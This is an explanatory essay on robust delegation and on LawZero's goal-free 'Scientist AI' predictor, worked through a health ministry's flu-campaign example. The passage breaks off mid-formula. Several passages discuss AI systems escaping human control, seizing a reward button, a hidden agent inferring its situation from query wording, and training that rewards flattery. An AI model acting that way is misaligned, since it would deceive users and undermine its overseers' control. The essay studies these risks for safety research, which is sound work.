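# Robust delegation when people rely on a predictor that has no goals

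## What is robust delegation, and what is a predictor without goals?

Robust delegation is the problem of handing work to something more capable than oneself and still getting what one wanted. Anyone who hires an expert faces a mild version of it. Researchers in the theory of artificial intelligence (AI) named the problem because they expect a severe version, in which the principal (the person or group who hands over a task) may one day be far less intelligent than the system that takes it on.

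Here, a predictor is a system that answers questions with probabilities and is not trained to bring about any outcome. Because it has no goals, it cannot have the wrong ones, which may remove some of the problem of robust delegation. But people act on a predictor's answers and may train later systems on them, so it is an open question how much of the problem remains for the people who rely on it.

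### Why an agent needs help from something smarter

This form of the problem comes from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI alignment. The survey begins with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. He sees the game only through the screen, changes it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Because she is smaller than that world, she cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of it, so some of what she wants is beyond what she can work out.

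Emmy is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her, so she can improve. She can make a tool, build a successor (a later system that takes over the work), or learn and grow. These are worth doing only if the result is more capable than she is now, and that creates the difficulty. Emmy has all the power in one sense, because she decides exactly what her successor will look like, yet the successor is much more intelligent than she is, which in another sense gives it the power.

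A health ministry could be in Emmy's position. It has to plan a winter flu vaccination campaign, but no official can work out how the infection will spread through a country of several million people. Suppose the ministry first considers an AI agent that would run the campaign itself, buying the doses, scheduling the clinics, writing to patients and changing the plan as the winter goes on.

Most people have this form of the problem in mind, in which a human tries to build an AI system that will reliably help with human goals. Demski and Garrabrant call it the AI alignment problem and describe two others. In the tiling agents problem, an agent tries to make sure that it can trust its own later selves; the name refers to a pattern that repeats from one tile to the next. In the harder case of stable self-improvement, an AI system builds a successor more intelligent than itself, and the successor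 has to remain trustworthy. The ministry would face that case if its agent wrote its own replacement for the following winter. The problem can also arise without AI. Kings worried about their heirs, and founders worry about whether an organisation will still serve its purpose after they leave.

Demski and Garrabrant doubt that the three forms are separate. For an agent inside its world, its future self is another part of the environment, so building a successor that shares its goals is much the same task as keeping its own goals steady over time.

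They trace the difficulty to two sources. First, the principal cannot fully state its goals. The instruction "Save the most lives" doesn't specify whether a child of two counts the same as a man of ninety, or whether the agent may frighten people into the clinics. The officials could probably answer each question as it came up, but they have not written the answers down and do not know in advance which questions will come. Second, the principal delegates because it wants a helper that learns things the principal does not know and acts where the principal cannot follow. Checking every step would save the ministry no work, but without checking, it cannot easily notice what it forgot to say.

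Malice is a small part of this problem. Demski and Garrabrant write that "we don't even know what it means not to be" malicious. The task also looks hard from the helper's side. MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, the web version of the chapter, illustrates this with an adult trying to help a toddler achieve the toddler's goals. The toddler may be too inconsistent to count as pursuing anything, may think in terms that make no sense to an adult, and may seem to want almost anything depending on how the adult words the question. The adult must be more capable than the toddler to be useful, but that difference also makes the toddler a poor supervisor.

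### The parts of the problem

Demski and Garrabrant divide the problem further, and four of the parts matter most here.

Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, means trusting that a more capable reasoner will serve one's goals without being able to predict what it will do. A driver visiting a new city plans the route but not every step, and trusts their later self to handle the rest. Classical decision theory has trouble modelling this ordinary kind of trust because it assumes a reasoner who already sees every logical consequence of what it knows. For such a reasoner, believing that its later self will act rationally amounts to already knowing what that self will do, which leaves no trust to explain. Theorists who drop this assumption have to avoid two failures. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust the output of their own reasoning are inconsistent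 (the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem of the logician Martin Löb). Agents that trust their future selves for no reason can put a task off for ever, always confident of doing it later. The positive results so far cover only limited kinds of decision-maker, such as one that accepts any option that is good enough.

Value loading means getting the principal's goals into whatever guides the choice. It becomes pressing when the helper is a new agent, which, unlike a later self, does not start out with those goals. If the ministry holds that a death in a remote village matters as much as a death in the capital, even where preventing it costs five times more, someone has to get that conviction into the agent.

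Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people select or optimise for the measure. Demski and Garrabrant's example is a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone. Taller people do tend to play better, but a coach who expects the trend to hold as strongly among the chosen players will predictably be disappointed. This is the mildest of the four mechanisms they distinguish. An agent that the ministry scored on doses given might likewise spend the winter on healthy office workers, who are easy to reach and seldom die of influenza.

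A principal who cannot write out their goals might instead point the helper to where those goals can be found. Demski and Garrabrant call this target a stable pointer to value, and they show why the obvious pointers are not stable. If a person presses a reward button when pleased, a capable system gets more reward by taking control of the button than by working out what the person wants. If the system is told to satisfy human preferences directly, it has a reason to hand out a drug that makes people want nothing except the drug. In each case, the designer chooses something to stand for what people value, and a strong optimiser manipulates that stand-in instead of providing what it stood for.

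### A system that only predicts

All of these problems involve a helper that pursues a goal. The ministry might therefore do without an agent and instead ask which of its vaccination plans will save the most lives.

The most developed design for a system that would only answer such questions is the Scientist AI. It comes from LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, so at the end of 2026 the Scientist AI is still a design supported by theoretical arguments. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) compare their aim to the laws of physics. Gravity pulls an apple down the same way whoever is underneath, and they want a system that describes the world just as impartially. The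 questions they would put to it are of the same kind as the ministry's, and include whether a drug will work against a lung disease and whether a policy will cut carbon emissions.

LawZero's researchers describe what such a system lacks by dividing agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness means having preferences about how the world turns out, all else being equal. A chess engine has it because it favours winning over losing. An image classifier also has it, though less obviously, if its developer has given errors on one class double weight for no reason in the data. Without that extra weight, the same classifier has no preference. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

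The ministry's campaign agent would rank high on intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a system needs all three to pose the danger of escaping human control, so removing any one would prevent most of that danger. They keep the intelligence, restrict the affordances to giving probabilities, and try to eliminate goal-directedness. They deliberately target two of the three because agency comes in degrees and a designer may fail to remove all of either. The argument is about what the system might do of its own accord and does not cover what people might do with it.

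### What a query is, and where the answer comes from

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines the predictor formally. A query is a pair (x, y), where y is a statement that is either true or false and x is the context that the predictor takes as given. The answer, Q(y | x), is a single number, the estimated probability that y is true if x is. For example, y could be "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", but not "Red is the best color", which expresses a preference rather than describing the world.

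"Plan A is the best plan" has the same defect, so the ministry has to rephrase. It might set y to "fewer than 2,000 people in the country die of influenza by 30 April" and x to "the ministry adopts plan A", together with what it knows about the population. Then it asks the same question about plans B and C. By repeating this for 1,000 deaths, 1,500 and so on, it can estimate how many deaths to expect under each plan and how uncertain that estimate is.

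The number should come as close as possible to the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a starting distribution once the data have been taken into account. The calculation starts with a great many theories of how the world works and gives each a prior weight. In the 2025 proposal this weight falls steeply with the length of the theory: ten extra bits of description make a theory 1,024 times less probable at the outset. The data then change the weights by the rule

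P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory).

To answer a query, one takes the probability of y under each theory and averages, using the new weights.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose there are only two theories, and they start with equal weight. Under the first, the vaccine stops people from passing the infection on, so vaccinating schoolchildren protects their grandparents. Under the second, it protects only the person who receives the dose. The records of past winters had a probability of 0.35 under the first theory and 0.15 under the second, so the weights become 0.7 and 0.3. Plan A, which vaccinates schoolchildren, has a 0.9 chance of keeping deaths below 2,000 under the first theory and a 0.2 chance under the second. The answer is the weighted average, 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A system that adopted only the leading theory would have reported 0.9,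 and the ministry would have gone into the winter far too confident. Bengio and his co-authors count protection against such overconfidence among the method's main safety benefits.

No computer can list all the theories, so the design approximates the posterior. LawZero plans to train a neural network on an objective that is minimized only when every answer matches the posterior. With more computing power, the network gets closer to the posterior, which itself changes as data are added. A second component, the Explainer, can propose intermediate statements ("children infect their grandparents over the holidays") for the predictor to assess and average over, which may improve on its immediate estimate. The training data also distinguish "X is true" from "someone said X", so a manufacturer's press release is treated as evidence that the manufacturer made a claim, not as a fact about the vaccine.

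Bengio and colleagues call a predictor of this kind honest in the narrow sense that its answers are calibrated, fair and non-strategic. Calibrated means that events given a probability of 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. An honest predictor can still be wrong. If the records of past winters missed deaths in rural districts, the posterior will reflect that gap, and so will even a perfect approximation of it.

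### No memory, and no stake in the outcome

Two further features are there to keep goals from creeping in.

The predictor keeps no memory between queries. Each answer depends only on the current (x, y), so the same query put twice gets the same number. This matters because, as Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025, an agent needs a lasting record of its goal and its progress to pursue that goal over time. If the ministry asks about plan A on Monday and plan B on Tuesday, the predictor carries nothing over from Monday that it could use to continue a scheme. This protection depends partly on the users. Staff who paste Monday's answer and the latest case counts into Tuesday's query supply the missing memory, and Bengio and colleagues describe that loop as a way to turn the system into an agent. They also concede that a hidden agent might piece together its situation from clues in the wording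 of a question.

The other feature is consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on what happens in the world after the predictor's answers are used. Under the 2026 requirement, developers may not reward, penalise, rank or select a version of the predictor because of the consequences of releasing its answers, whether those consequences have already happened or are only predicted or desired. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also excludes comparing several saved versions of the network and keeping the one that made the smallest errors after release. Because an answer can change the outcome it describes, selecting for later accuracy would favour versions that make the world easier to predict.

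LawZero contrasts this with the way companies train today's assistants to please. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* traces flattery and other unintended goals to that practice, arguing that it trains a model to "care" about the effects of its own words.

In the ministry's case, LawZero could not treat the minister's approval of the answer, or a fall in deaths after the ministry followed it, as a reason to adjust the predictor. It could still train the predictor to forecast deaths, including those that would follow from publishing a forecast, because only selection for consequences is forbidden. It could also include the April death count as an ordinary record in a larger dataset for a later training run.

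### The code around the predictor

A bare predictor maps queries to numbers. The ministry would use it only through a scaffold, the code that puts questions to the predictor and uses or releases its answers. Here the scaffold would break the ministry's question into queries, send them one by one and arrange the results in a table. If it also sorts the table and puts one plan at the top, whoever wrote the scaffold chose the sorting rule. Bengio and his co-authors therefore require every such choice to follow explicit criteria that people can audit.

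The guardrail is a check that withholds an answer or action when the predicted rise in harm passes a threshold. It also uses a predictor, but to estimate how much more likely a specified harm becomes if the system releases the answer than if it stays silent. People have to name the harm and set the threshold.

The distinction between these parts matters because a scaffold can be an agent even when the predictor is not. Bengio and colleagues note that a scaffold may call on an untrusted agentic model as well as a guardrail, and the whole system may then be agentic. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (2026), or *AI Safety* for short, gives the example of an agentic scaffold that proposes to deploy a software patch while the predictor, in a supervisory role, forecasts the results of possible actions. Checking the actions of other AI systems is also the first use LawZero has in mind for the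 Scientist AI. However, LawZero presented the formal safety case as an argument about only one risk, that the predictor itself develops hidden goals, and said that it does not by itself cover deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes.

### Who delegates to whom

Suppose that plan A comes out ahead at every threshold and the minister signs it. The ministry may not have delegated anything in Demski and Garrabrant's sense, since it built no successor, the predictor pursued no goal, and a human signed the decision. Yet the officials handed over a judgment they could not have made themselves and acted on the result. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that even a pure question-answering system affects the world through users who act on its answers, and that it can therefore be regarded as an agent that works indirectly. On that view, by acting on the predictor's answers, the ministry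 restores the ability to affect the world that the designers had removed.

Citizens are principals too, because they entrusted the ministry with their health before it delegated anything to a machine. The ministry then left the wording of the queries to the scaffold's programmers and the choice of prior and data to LawZero. All of these people have goals, which may differ, while the predictor has none. When the first clinics open under plan A, who has delegated what to whom?

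## Does the problem disappear if the system builds no successor?

There is a good case that the problem disappears if the system builds no successor. Demski and Garrabrant worry about an agent that hands its goals to something more capable, and the ministry's predictor has no goals, its own or anyone else's. It will not run the clinics or write its own replacement. If plan A goes badly, the officials can drop it in January, and the predictor has no goal that would lead it to resist. On this view, the ministry has consulted a very good reference work, and loyalty is not a concern.

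The case is strongest for the technical obstacles that researchers found by studying agents. Several of them need a goal to get started.

### Obstacles that need a goal

The Löbian obstacle arises for an agent that acts only when it has proved, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. Suppose it considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. The agent cannot foresee the successor's actions, but it knows that the successor will have proved each one safe. To approve the successor, the agent must also prove that whatever T proves safe really is safe.

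Löb's theorem blocks that step. If T proves the statement "if T proves P, then P", then T already proves P. An agent that took the step for every P could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. An agent that took it only where the theorem allows would have to prove each action safe before the successor performed it, which defeats the purpose of having a successor. As MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper on Vingean reflection, explains, an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The agent could instead give its successor a weaker system whose soundness T can prove, but then each generation would reason with a weaker system than the one before.

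The predictor never needs this step, because it approves no successor and doesn't need a proof before it acts. It also reasons in probabilities, which alone might be enough to avoid the Löbian obstacle. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They also sketch conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would not choose to rewrite itself. Their results are modest. In one, the agent chooses its whole policy in a single calculation, so it has no later self to trust. Another rules out certain failures of the agent to coordinate with itself, but only by making what they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". Still, a probabilistic agent may also avoid the obstacle, so the predictor's avoiding it is weak evidence for giving up agents.

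The procrastination paradox requires an endless line of agents and a button. Each agent achieves its goal if it or any later agent presses the button, and each follows the rule "press unless you can prove that someone later will". Suppose every agent trusts the next one's reasoning. The first agent works out that its successor will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will. It concludes that the button will be pressed, so it doesn't press it. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. A known deadline would prevent this, because the last agent before it would have nobody to rely on.

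A predictor has nothing to put off, because it answers each query and stops, with no job left for a later answer to finish. The ministry's officials can still put off acting. If they expect a better forecast next week, from fresher case counts, they have a reason to wait, and next week they may have the same reason again. The flu season sets a deadline, so they will probably just start late. They could put off a decision with no deadline, such as whether to rebuild the country's hospitals, for much longer.

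The motive to seize a reward signal is harder to remove from an agent. In MIRI's chapter, a designer moves the reward button into a sealed box inside the agent, makes the box intelligent, and has it punish tampering, but an agent that understands its situation still wants to control the box. The motive disappears only when the agent uses the current box to score each plan's expected outcome, because a plan to hack the box then scores badly. The designer still has to decide what to put in the box.

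Consequence-invariant training removes the signal instead. Nothing that happens in the clinics can change the predictor's score in that training run, so tampering with their records would not raise the score.

Bengio and colleagues also state this idea as a symmetry. If two futures are equally likely under the prior, and swapping them while leaving the past unchanged would alter how the training process behaves, then something in that process favours one of them. They require that no such swap change the training process, and they prove that the Bayesian posterior meets this requirement. In one of their examples, a number moves up and down a line, and the released forecasts influence its direction. A predictor with the mirror symmetry cannot steer the number to +5 from both sides, because any pull towards +5 on one side comes with an equal pull towards −5 on the other. It can still steer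 the number to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection this symmetry gives therefore depends on how many such swaps the real world allows, which Bengio and colleagues leave as an open question.

### What training might produce instead

So far we have assumed that the predictor turned out as its designers intended. A real network will match the posterior only roughly, and it might have picked up a goal by accident during training. If it had, the ministry would be dealing with an agent that looked like a predictor. The central theorem of the 2026 safety case is about how likely that is.

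To define a dangerous predictor, people must first name a harmful event, H. They then compare two situations: the predictor answers with its guardrail in place, or it never answers. The residual risk is the log-odds of H in the first situation minus the log-odds in the second, where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). People also set A_safe, the largest increase they will tolerate. If they choose 0.69, they accept a doubling of the odds, for example from about 1 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000. A predictor counts as dangerous when its residual risk exceeds A_safe.

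Training involves chance, since two runs with different starting weights give different networks. One can therefore ask how probable it is that a run yields a dangerous predictor. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands according to their loss, meaning their score on the training objective, and prove that at every step of training

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

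R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are still random. Training can multiply the dangerous share of any band by at most C_bad, so after training each band's share is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is an average of these shares over the bands, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

To use invented numbers, if one predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 1, which guarantees nothing. The result is therefore only as strong as the argument that both the share and the multiplier are small, and nobody can compute either directly.

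The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could slowly damage 100 healthy users. Suppose this damage would require the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 replies to each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1 per cent of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

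They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure's persuasiveness depends on independence, and a network's errors are often related. A predictor that had wrongly learned that reassurance never hurts anyone could make all 10,000 errors because of that one mistake. Bengio and colleagues expect the training objective to penalise a mistake that broad. The argument seems weakest when the harmful errors lie in directions where a predictor can vary widely with little change in its loss. They concede that the rarity can collapse in that case.

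They expect C_bad to be small because no training signal favours harm. Training could then favour dangerous predictors only if they happened to differ from the others in some ordinary feature, such as the size of the network's gradients. Experiments can more easily provide evidence against these claims than for them. If a red team found many dangerous predictors in a narrow band, that would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but a team that found none might have missed them.

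A simpler result does not need C_bad. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so its residual risk approaches that of the posterior behind the same guardrail. This result requires assuming that the posterior's guardrail is adequate over a whole series of answers, which does not follow from checking each answer separately. Suppose the guardrail withholds any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by 0.05 or more, and the ministry receives 200 answers that each raise them by 0.01. If the increases add up, the log-odds rise by 2 and the odds of harm grow about sevenfold without the guardrail withholding any answer.

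### What the theorem leaves to people

Both results measure danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, which may differ from the true risk. Suppose one batch of vaccine causes a rare heart condition and the data contain no sign of it. The posterior gives the harm a low probability, so the guardrail lets the forecast for plan A through. The predictor does not count as dangerous, because its forecast matched the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call it "a separate, credible question" whether the data are rich enough for the posterior to reflect a hazard, and their theorems do not answer it.

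Besides misuse and honest mistakes, they put several other things out of scope:

- the safety of agentic scaffolds built on top of the predictor
- a prior or dataset that somebody has engineered to steer the answers
- hostile queries, and deployments in which several predictors interact.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the safety case, concludes that accuracy and safety do not trade off. That is plausible for hidden goals, since a predictor that deceives people about harm has to give inaccurate answers. It does not hold for misuse, because a more accurate predictor is also more useful to someone who wants to start an outbreak and asks which districts it would hit hardest.

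People also have to choose H. Bengio and colleagues remark that defining harm well enough to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They reply that H need not be perfect here, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, and the predictor is not trying to get around it. That reply is fair, but the guardrail still does not check for harms that nobody named.

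Their framework also treats silence as the cautious option, and they say that settings where silence is risky need separate analysis. The ministry is in such a setting, because if the guardrail withholds the forecast in October, influenza will still arrive and the officials will have to plan without the forecast.

### The dispute over tool AI

An earlier version of this argument took place in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, explaining why he would not recommend donations to the organisation that later became MIRI. One of his objections was that its researchers had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool. Google Maps works out a good route and displays it, but it does not drive the car, and the driver can ignore the route. Karnofsky suggested that a far more general AI could work the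 same way. It would calculate which action scored best on some measure, then show the user that action, its likely results and the alternatives.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"* the same year. A driver can look over a route and knows roughly what makes one good, but a plan to cure a disease, picked from an enormous space of possible plans, would have more consequences than anyone could read. The tool would have to select which consequences to show, and choosing well would require knowing what the user cares about. Yudkowsky concluded that the hard part of the problem remained in Karnofsky's proposal, in the instruction to summarise the results for the user.

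The two positions are compatible. Karnofsky was right that a tool with no stake in the outcome has no motive to get its advice followed, and this is much of what LawZero wants from consequence-invariant training. Yudkowsky's point is about what the user gets to see, and it applies even to a perfectly obedient tool. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, the Scientist AI's predictor only assesses the statements it receives and does not pick out the important consequences. The programmers of the scaffold now have that job, which Yudkowsky thought too hard for the tool. If plan A saves lives overall by closing the clinics in remote villages, the ministry's table of expected deaths will not show the closures unless someone wrote a query about them.

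Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, added an economic objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that even if tools are safe, their owners will turn them into agents. Having a human approve every step is slow and expensive, so a firm that lets its system act on its own will outcompete one that does not. Agents should also become more intelligent than tools, since they can choose which data to collect and how to use their computing time.

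Rob Wiblin raised the same worry when he interviewed Bengio in 2026 for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast on AI risk. He mentioned the criticism that an oracle is too easy to convert into an agent, because someone can ask it how likely each action is to achieve a goal and then take the action with the highest probability. Bengio agreed that this can be done and said that LawZero intends to do it in a way that keeps the safety guarantees. He accepted that his past talks had focused heavily on predictors without goals, while "what the world is demanding" is agents.

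Bengio and colleagues answer the worry about competition by suggesting that audited scaffold code or human staff can search databases and run experiments while the predictor stays unchanged. They add that their argument does not cover a predictor trained on the results of its own interactions. Whether people can trust an agent built this way is a separate question, but Branwen's prediction about what developers would want has held up well.

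### Are the ministry and its predictor one agent?

A more abstract reason to think that the problem moves comes from Demski and Garrabrant, who treat an agent's future self as just another part of its environment. In a comment on MIRI's chapter, Garrabrant wrote that people find it much easier to change themselves over time than to make a clone and change the clone, but that the difference is not fundamental.

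If that is right, it matters less that the predictor builds nothing. Last winter's ministry worked without a predictor, and the ministry that followed it works with one. The later ministry is more capable, and the earlier one cannot foresee its decisions. The later ministry is a successor in the sense that matters to Demski and Garrabrant, and the officials created it when they adopted the predictor. This fits the vocabulary of Demski and colleagues, who treat an agent over time as a collection of "agent-moments" that we group into a single identity, and who also study trust between moments that do not belong to the same agent.

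But describing the ministry and the predictor as one agent may only give the users a new name. A ministry also becomes more capable when it buys spreadsheets, and we don't need a theory of succession to explain that. The description is worth having only if it clarifies something that "officials use a predictor" leaves obscure. It seems to do so in two places.

Optimisation is one way the problem can return. The predictor selects nothing, and officials without it could not search very far. But if the staff generate 10,000 variants of the vaccination plan and keep whichever has the lowest forecast of deaths, they and the predictor together form a strong optimiser. This brings back Goodhart's law, which looked like a problem for agents. A Bayesian predictor helps with the mildest form, the coach's disappointment with tall players, because a proper posterior already allows for noise in the measure.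 MIRI's chapter makes the same point, but warns that exact Bayesian estimates are often impossible to compute and deserve trust only if the prior covers the real world. It also raises the harder question of whether any prior can account for the faults of proposals optimised to score well under that same prior. Inspecting the predictor alone would not reveal this danger, because the optimisation comes from the staff's search.

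The other is change over time. Demski and colleagues define trust in a way that the ministry could use: one agent-moment trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. Whether the ministry trusts its later self therefore depends on which modifications are available. After five winters with the predictor, the ministry might have let its own disease modellers go and begun stating its aims as numbers with dates, because those make good queries. It might also have lost the conviction that a death in a remote village matters as much as a death in the capital, because no query mentioned it. The officials of the first winter could be content with the later ministry's forecasts and still want to restore that conviction or rehire the modellers. This is the kind of failure to preserve goals that the tiling agents problem describes, and it can happen even when the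 predictor has no goals.

The single-agent description is misleading in other respects. The formal results in *Understanding Trust* assume an agent with one utility function and one set of beliefs, and a ministry has neither. Treating the minister, the programmers and the citizens as parts of one agent also obscures whose goals the arrangement serves and who is responsible, since only some of them can answer to a court or an electorate. Outside the two uses above, it is usually clearer to speak of the users.

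The problem of Vingean reflection remains under either description, because it arises whenever a helper is better at something than the person who relies on it, whether or not the helper has goals. The officials cannot work out the 0.69 for plan A themselves, so they must judge the predictor by general features, such as how LawZero trained it and how its earlier forecasts turned out. They now have to trust an answer instead of an action, which is easier in one way, because they can decline to act on the answer. The theory of deference addresses what would make that trust rational.

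The table sorts the parts of the problem on the assumption that training has produced the predictor its designers intended.

| Part of the problem | What happens to it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Löbian obstacle | Lapses | The predictor never has to approve a successor's proofs |
| Procrastination paradox | Lapses for the predictor | It has no task to put off, though officials can still wait for a better forecast |
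| Motive to seize a reward signal | Lapses | Nothing that happens after release affects the training score |
| Keeping goals stable over time | Passes to people | The ministry's aims can drift as it comes to rely on the predictor |
| Value loading | Passes to people | Someone must choose the queries, the harms and the thresholds |
| Goodhart's law | Changes form | The staff's search supplies the pressure that an agent would have supplied |
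| Vingean reflection | Changes form | People must trust answers they could not have worked out, instead of actions |

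## When is it rational to let a predictor's probabilities guide a decision?

Before the officials act on the predictor's 0.69 for plan A, they need to know which beliefs about the predictor would make doing so rational. Philosophers study this human side of Vingean reflection as deference, which means adopting another's probability as one's own or letting it determine one's choice.

### Treating the predictor as an expert

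The best-known principle comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who wrote in 1984 about a person's own future opinions. Suppose someone learned that tomorrow they would be 80 per cent confident of rain. If they expect to be better informed tomorrow and to reason well, they should be 80 per cent confident today. Philosophers have since extended this reflection principle to other experts. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, write the general form as

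π(· | P = ρ) = ρ.

Here π represents the deferring person's probabilities and P represents the expert's, whatever they turn out to be. If the person supposes that the expert's probabilities are ρ, they adopt ρ under that supposition. Officials who follow this principle would assign plan A a probability of 0.69 on learning that the predictor does.

The statistician I. J. Good gave a reason to want such information. His 1967 theorem shows that people who maximise expected utility never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before they choose, as long as they will update on it properly and looking does not itself change the outcome.

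Suppose the officials think it equally likely that the vaccine does or does not stop people from passing the infection on. Plan A would save 1,000 lives if it does and 200 if it doesn't, while plan B would save 700 either way. If they had to choose now, they would pick B, because A saves only 600 on average. But they will soon receive a free forecast that puts the probability that the vaccine blocks transmission at either 90 or 10 per cent. They think the two forecasts equally likely and would adopt whichever one arrives. At 90 per cent, they would switch to plan A, which would then save 920 lives on average. At 10 per cent, they would stay with B and save 700. Before the forecast arrives, they can therefore expect to save 810 lives instead of 700. If the forecast could not change their choice, they would still expect to save 700.

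### Experts who are unsure of themselves

The reflection principle fails for experts that Dorst and colleagues call modest, meaning that they are not certain that their own opinions are the ones that deserve deference. Suppose ρ gives only 70 per cent to the statement "the expert's probabilities are ρ". When the officials condition on that statement, they must be certain of it, so they cannot also adopt ρ.

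LawZero's predictor would probably be modest in roughly this sense. Bengio and colleagues point out that people can ask it whether the exact posterior for a query lies within a given interval. With limited computing power, it will usually give such a statement a probability strictly between 0 and 1. It could therefore answer 0.69 for plan A while allowing that the exact posterior may be 0.6.

Several philosophers have proposed a repair, New Reflection, under which the person adopts the opinions the expert would have after learning that its own opinions are the expert ones. New Reflection is too weak. Suppose the officials know that the predictor gives "severe" a probability of only 20 per cent in severe winters, and gives "mild" only 20 per cent in mild ones. They should bet against it every time. Yet they can satisfy New Reflection, because updating the predictor's probabilities on which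 of the two forecasts it gave would reveal what kind of winter it was.

Dorst and colleagues start from decisions instead. On their account, to defer to an expert is to prefer, for any choice one might face, that the expert's probabilities settle it. The expert contributes only the probabilities. The person's own utilities still determine how good each outcome would be, so the ministry keeps its view about deaths in remote villages. They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust:

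E_π(X | E_P(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t.

X can be any uncertain quantity, such as the number of lives a plan will save. E_P(X) is the expert's estimate of X, and E_π(X) is the deferring person's estimate. If the person supposes that the expert's estimate is at least t, their own estimate under that supposition must also be at least t. The same holds for "at most", since X can also be the negative of a quantity.

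A failure of Total Trust makes people want to keep the decision themselves. Suppose the predictor will estimate that plan A saves either 1,100 or 800 lives, but conditional on an estimate of 1,100, the officials expect plan A to save only 900. Plan B is certain to save 950. If the predictor's estimates settled the choice, the ministry would adopt plan A whenever the estimate was 1,100. The officials expect that to save 50 fewer lives than plan B, so they would rather choose plan B now.

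The condition has to cover every quantity, because trusting the expert on each separate statement is not enough. Dorst and colleagues give a case with three possibilities in which a person trusts all of the expert's probabilities, including the conditional ones, but still disagrees with the expert about a bet. The bet pays 29 in the first possibility and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. It has a positive expected value on every set of probabilities the expert might have, but the person values it at −0.26. Officials could likewise trust the forecast for each death threshold and, without contradicting themselves, reject the predictor's estimate of a plan's total cost.

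### What the officials must already believe

Total Trust requires a person's prior probabilities to be a weighted average of the opinions they think the expert might have. If the officials give plan A a 30 per cent chance of success and are sure that the predictor will give it at least a 50 per cent chance, they cannot totally trust the predictor. They have to revise their own opinion or regard the predictor as mistaken.

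Each opinion the expert might have must also be a weighted average of the other opinions that opinion leaves open and what the expert would think after learning that this opinion was its own. The predictor that is wrong about every winter does not meet this condition.

This shows the officials which beliefs are consistent with each other, but not whether the predictor deserves their trust. A ministry that thought somebody had tampered with the training data could consistently refuse to defer to the predictor. To judge whether it deserves trust, the officials need evidence of its accuracy, and a league table based on one measure may not be enough. Totally trusting an expert's estimate of some quantity is equivalent to expecting it to be more accurate than one's own by every measure under which forecasters expect their honest estimate to score best. A person can expect the expert to do better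 on one such measure, the Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome), without trusting the expert's probability for even a single statement.

### Following a forecast and correcting it

People rarely defer to anyone on every question. The ministry may defer to the predictor about influenza but to nobody about what a life in a remote village is worth. When deference is limited to certain questions, Total Trust is weaker than the reflection principle, even if the expert is not modest. Dorst and colleagues show this with an example that can be recast as a decision about an emergency ward.

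Suppose four kinds of winter are equally likely, two severe and two mild. The predictor puts the probability of a severe winter at 100 per cent in one of the severe winters, 0 in one of the mild winters, and 60 per cent in the other two. The ward costs 55 to open, and it brings benefits worth 100 in a severe winter and nothing in a mild one. If the ministry never opens the ward, it gains nothing, and if it always does, it loses 5 on average. If it opens the ward whenever the forecast makes that worthwhile, it gains 8.75 on average, so the officials are right to rely on the predictor's probabilities rather than decide in advance.

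In this example, a forecast of 60 per cent comes true only half the time. Officials who knew that would open the ward only when the forecast was 100 per cent, and would gain 11.25. Total Trust therefore justifies following the forecast rather than ignoring it, but not taking the number at face value when one can correct it.

### What calibration guarantees

Calibration removes the need for that correction. A forecaster is calibrated if

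E[y | p] = p,

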